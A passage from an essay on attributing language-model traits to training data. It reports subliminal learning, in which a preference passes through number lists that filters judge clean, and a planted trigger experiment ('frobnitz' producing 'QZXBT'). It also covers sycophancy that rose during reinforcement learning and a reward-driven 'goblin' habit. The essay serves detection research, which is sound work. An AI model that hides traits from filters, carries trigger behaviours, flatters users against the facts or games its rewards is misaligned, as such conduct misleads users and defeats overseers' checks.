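A trait can even pass through text with no meaningful words. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student became more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favorite animal.

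No search for "cat" or any related word would find the source, and a person reading the lists would see nothing unusual. But the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues observed it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions at the start of a conversation. In one version with wolves, the student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, and in 13% when it was empty. The original model did so 9% of the time.

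Influence methods do not need readable clues, so they might succeed here. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that three gradient-based methods, including EK-FAC, identified the responsible data in some settings but not reliably. Removing individual tokens worked better than removing whole examples.

### When the model writes its own training text

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. An index of published training data does not contain these answers. Yang and colleagues could not score this stage because the developers had released only prompts and rewards. This is a serious gap because Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most during reinforcement learning, from 82% to 94%.

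Attribution must also account for how each answer affects later training data. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu and Wu, 2025) avoids this problem by tracing influence within a single round of training. *RL-IF* (2026) extends attribution over several rounds and divides an answer's influence into an optimization effect on the model's parameters and a sampling effect on the data the model later produces.

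*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution on a behavior with a known cause. A small model learned to write the meaningless word "QZXBT" whenever a prompt contained "frobnitz". A few practice examples introduced the association, and a bonus reward for some of the early answers containing "QZXBT" then reinforced it. In an earlier, similar setup, removing the rewarded answers and retraining reduced the behavior by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing other answers at random changed nothing.

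The attribution methods found when the model was learning, but not which answers had taught it. About 40% of the answers they ranked highest had received the bonus, compared with 9% by chance, but ranking answers by gradient size, with no information about the behavior, did about as well. Among answers from the steps in which the bonus applied, every method was close to chance. A more promising result was that the gradient for the "QZXBT" tokens alone pointed toward the behavior in all three runs.

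A text search would have immediately found every answer containing "QZXBT" if the training logs had kept the text, but they stored only hashes, short codes that cannot be turned back into the answers. Even with the text, a search would not have shown which answers earned the bonus, since only half were eligible.

A trait may also come from something the model never reads. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with rewards from a judge model. The trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the judge's instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and social harmony than when they played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, so the result shows only that the effect is possible. An index of the model's training data would not contain the judge's instructions.

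### What text search can still do

A defender of text search can reply that an index is useful even when it doesn't explain a trait, because it can find candidates for a closer look and rule out simple copying. Blank and colleagues searched for overt sycophancy and found none, which ruled out simple copying and let them look for a less obvious explanation. They then used a judge model to test whether the chosen answers were more agreeable in general.

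The best example of finding candidates is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. Counting the word in later conversations showed that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions. OpenAI then took answers generated during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for the answers containing those words.

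The habit had also spread to conversations without that personality. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further checks found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI suspects that the habit entered later training data through the model's own answers. It removed the reward and filtered the examples, but reports no experiment that separates the effects of the two changes.

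Word counts worked because the habit came with an unusual word, and because OpenAI could search the model's answers along with their rewards. Sycophancy has no such word, but saving answers with their rewards would still let developers check whether phrases like "you're absolutely right" earn higher rewards when the user is wrong. At infini-gram's 7 bytes per token, an index of 10 billion tokens of answers would take up only 70 GB.
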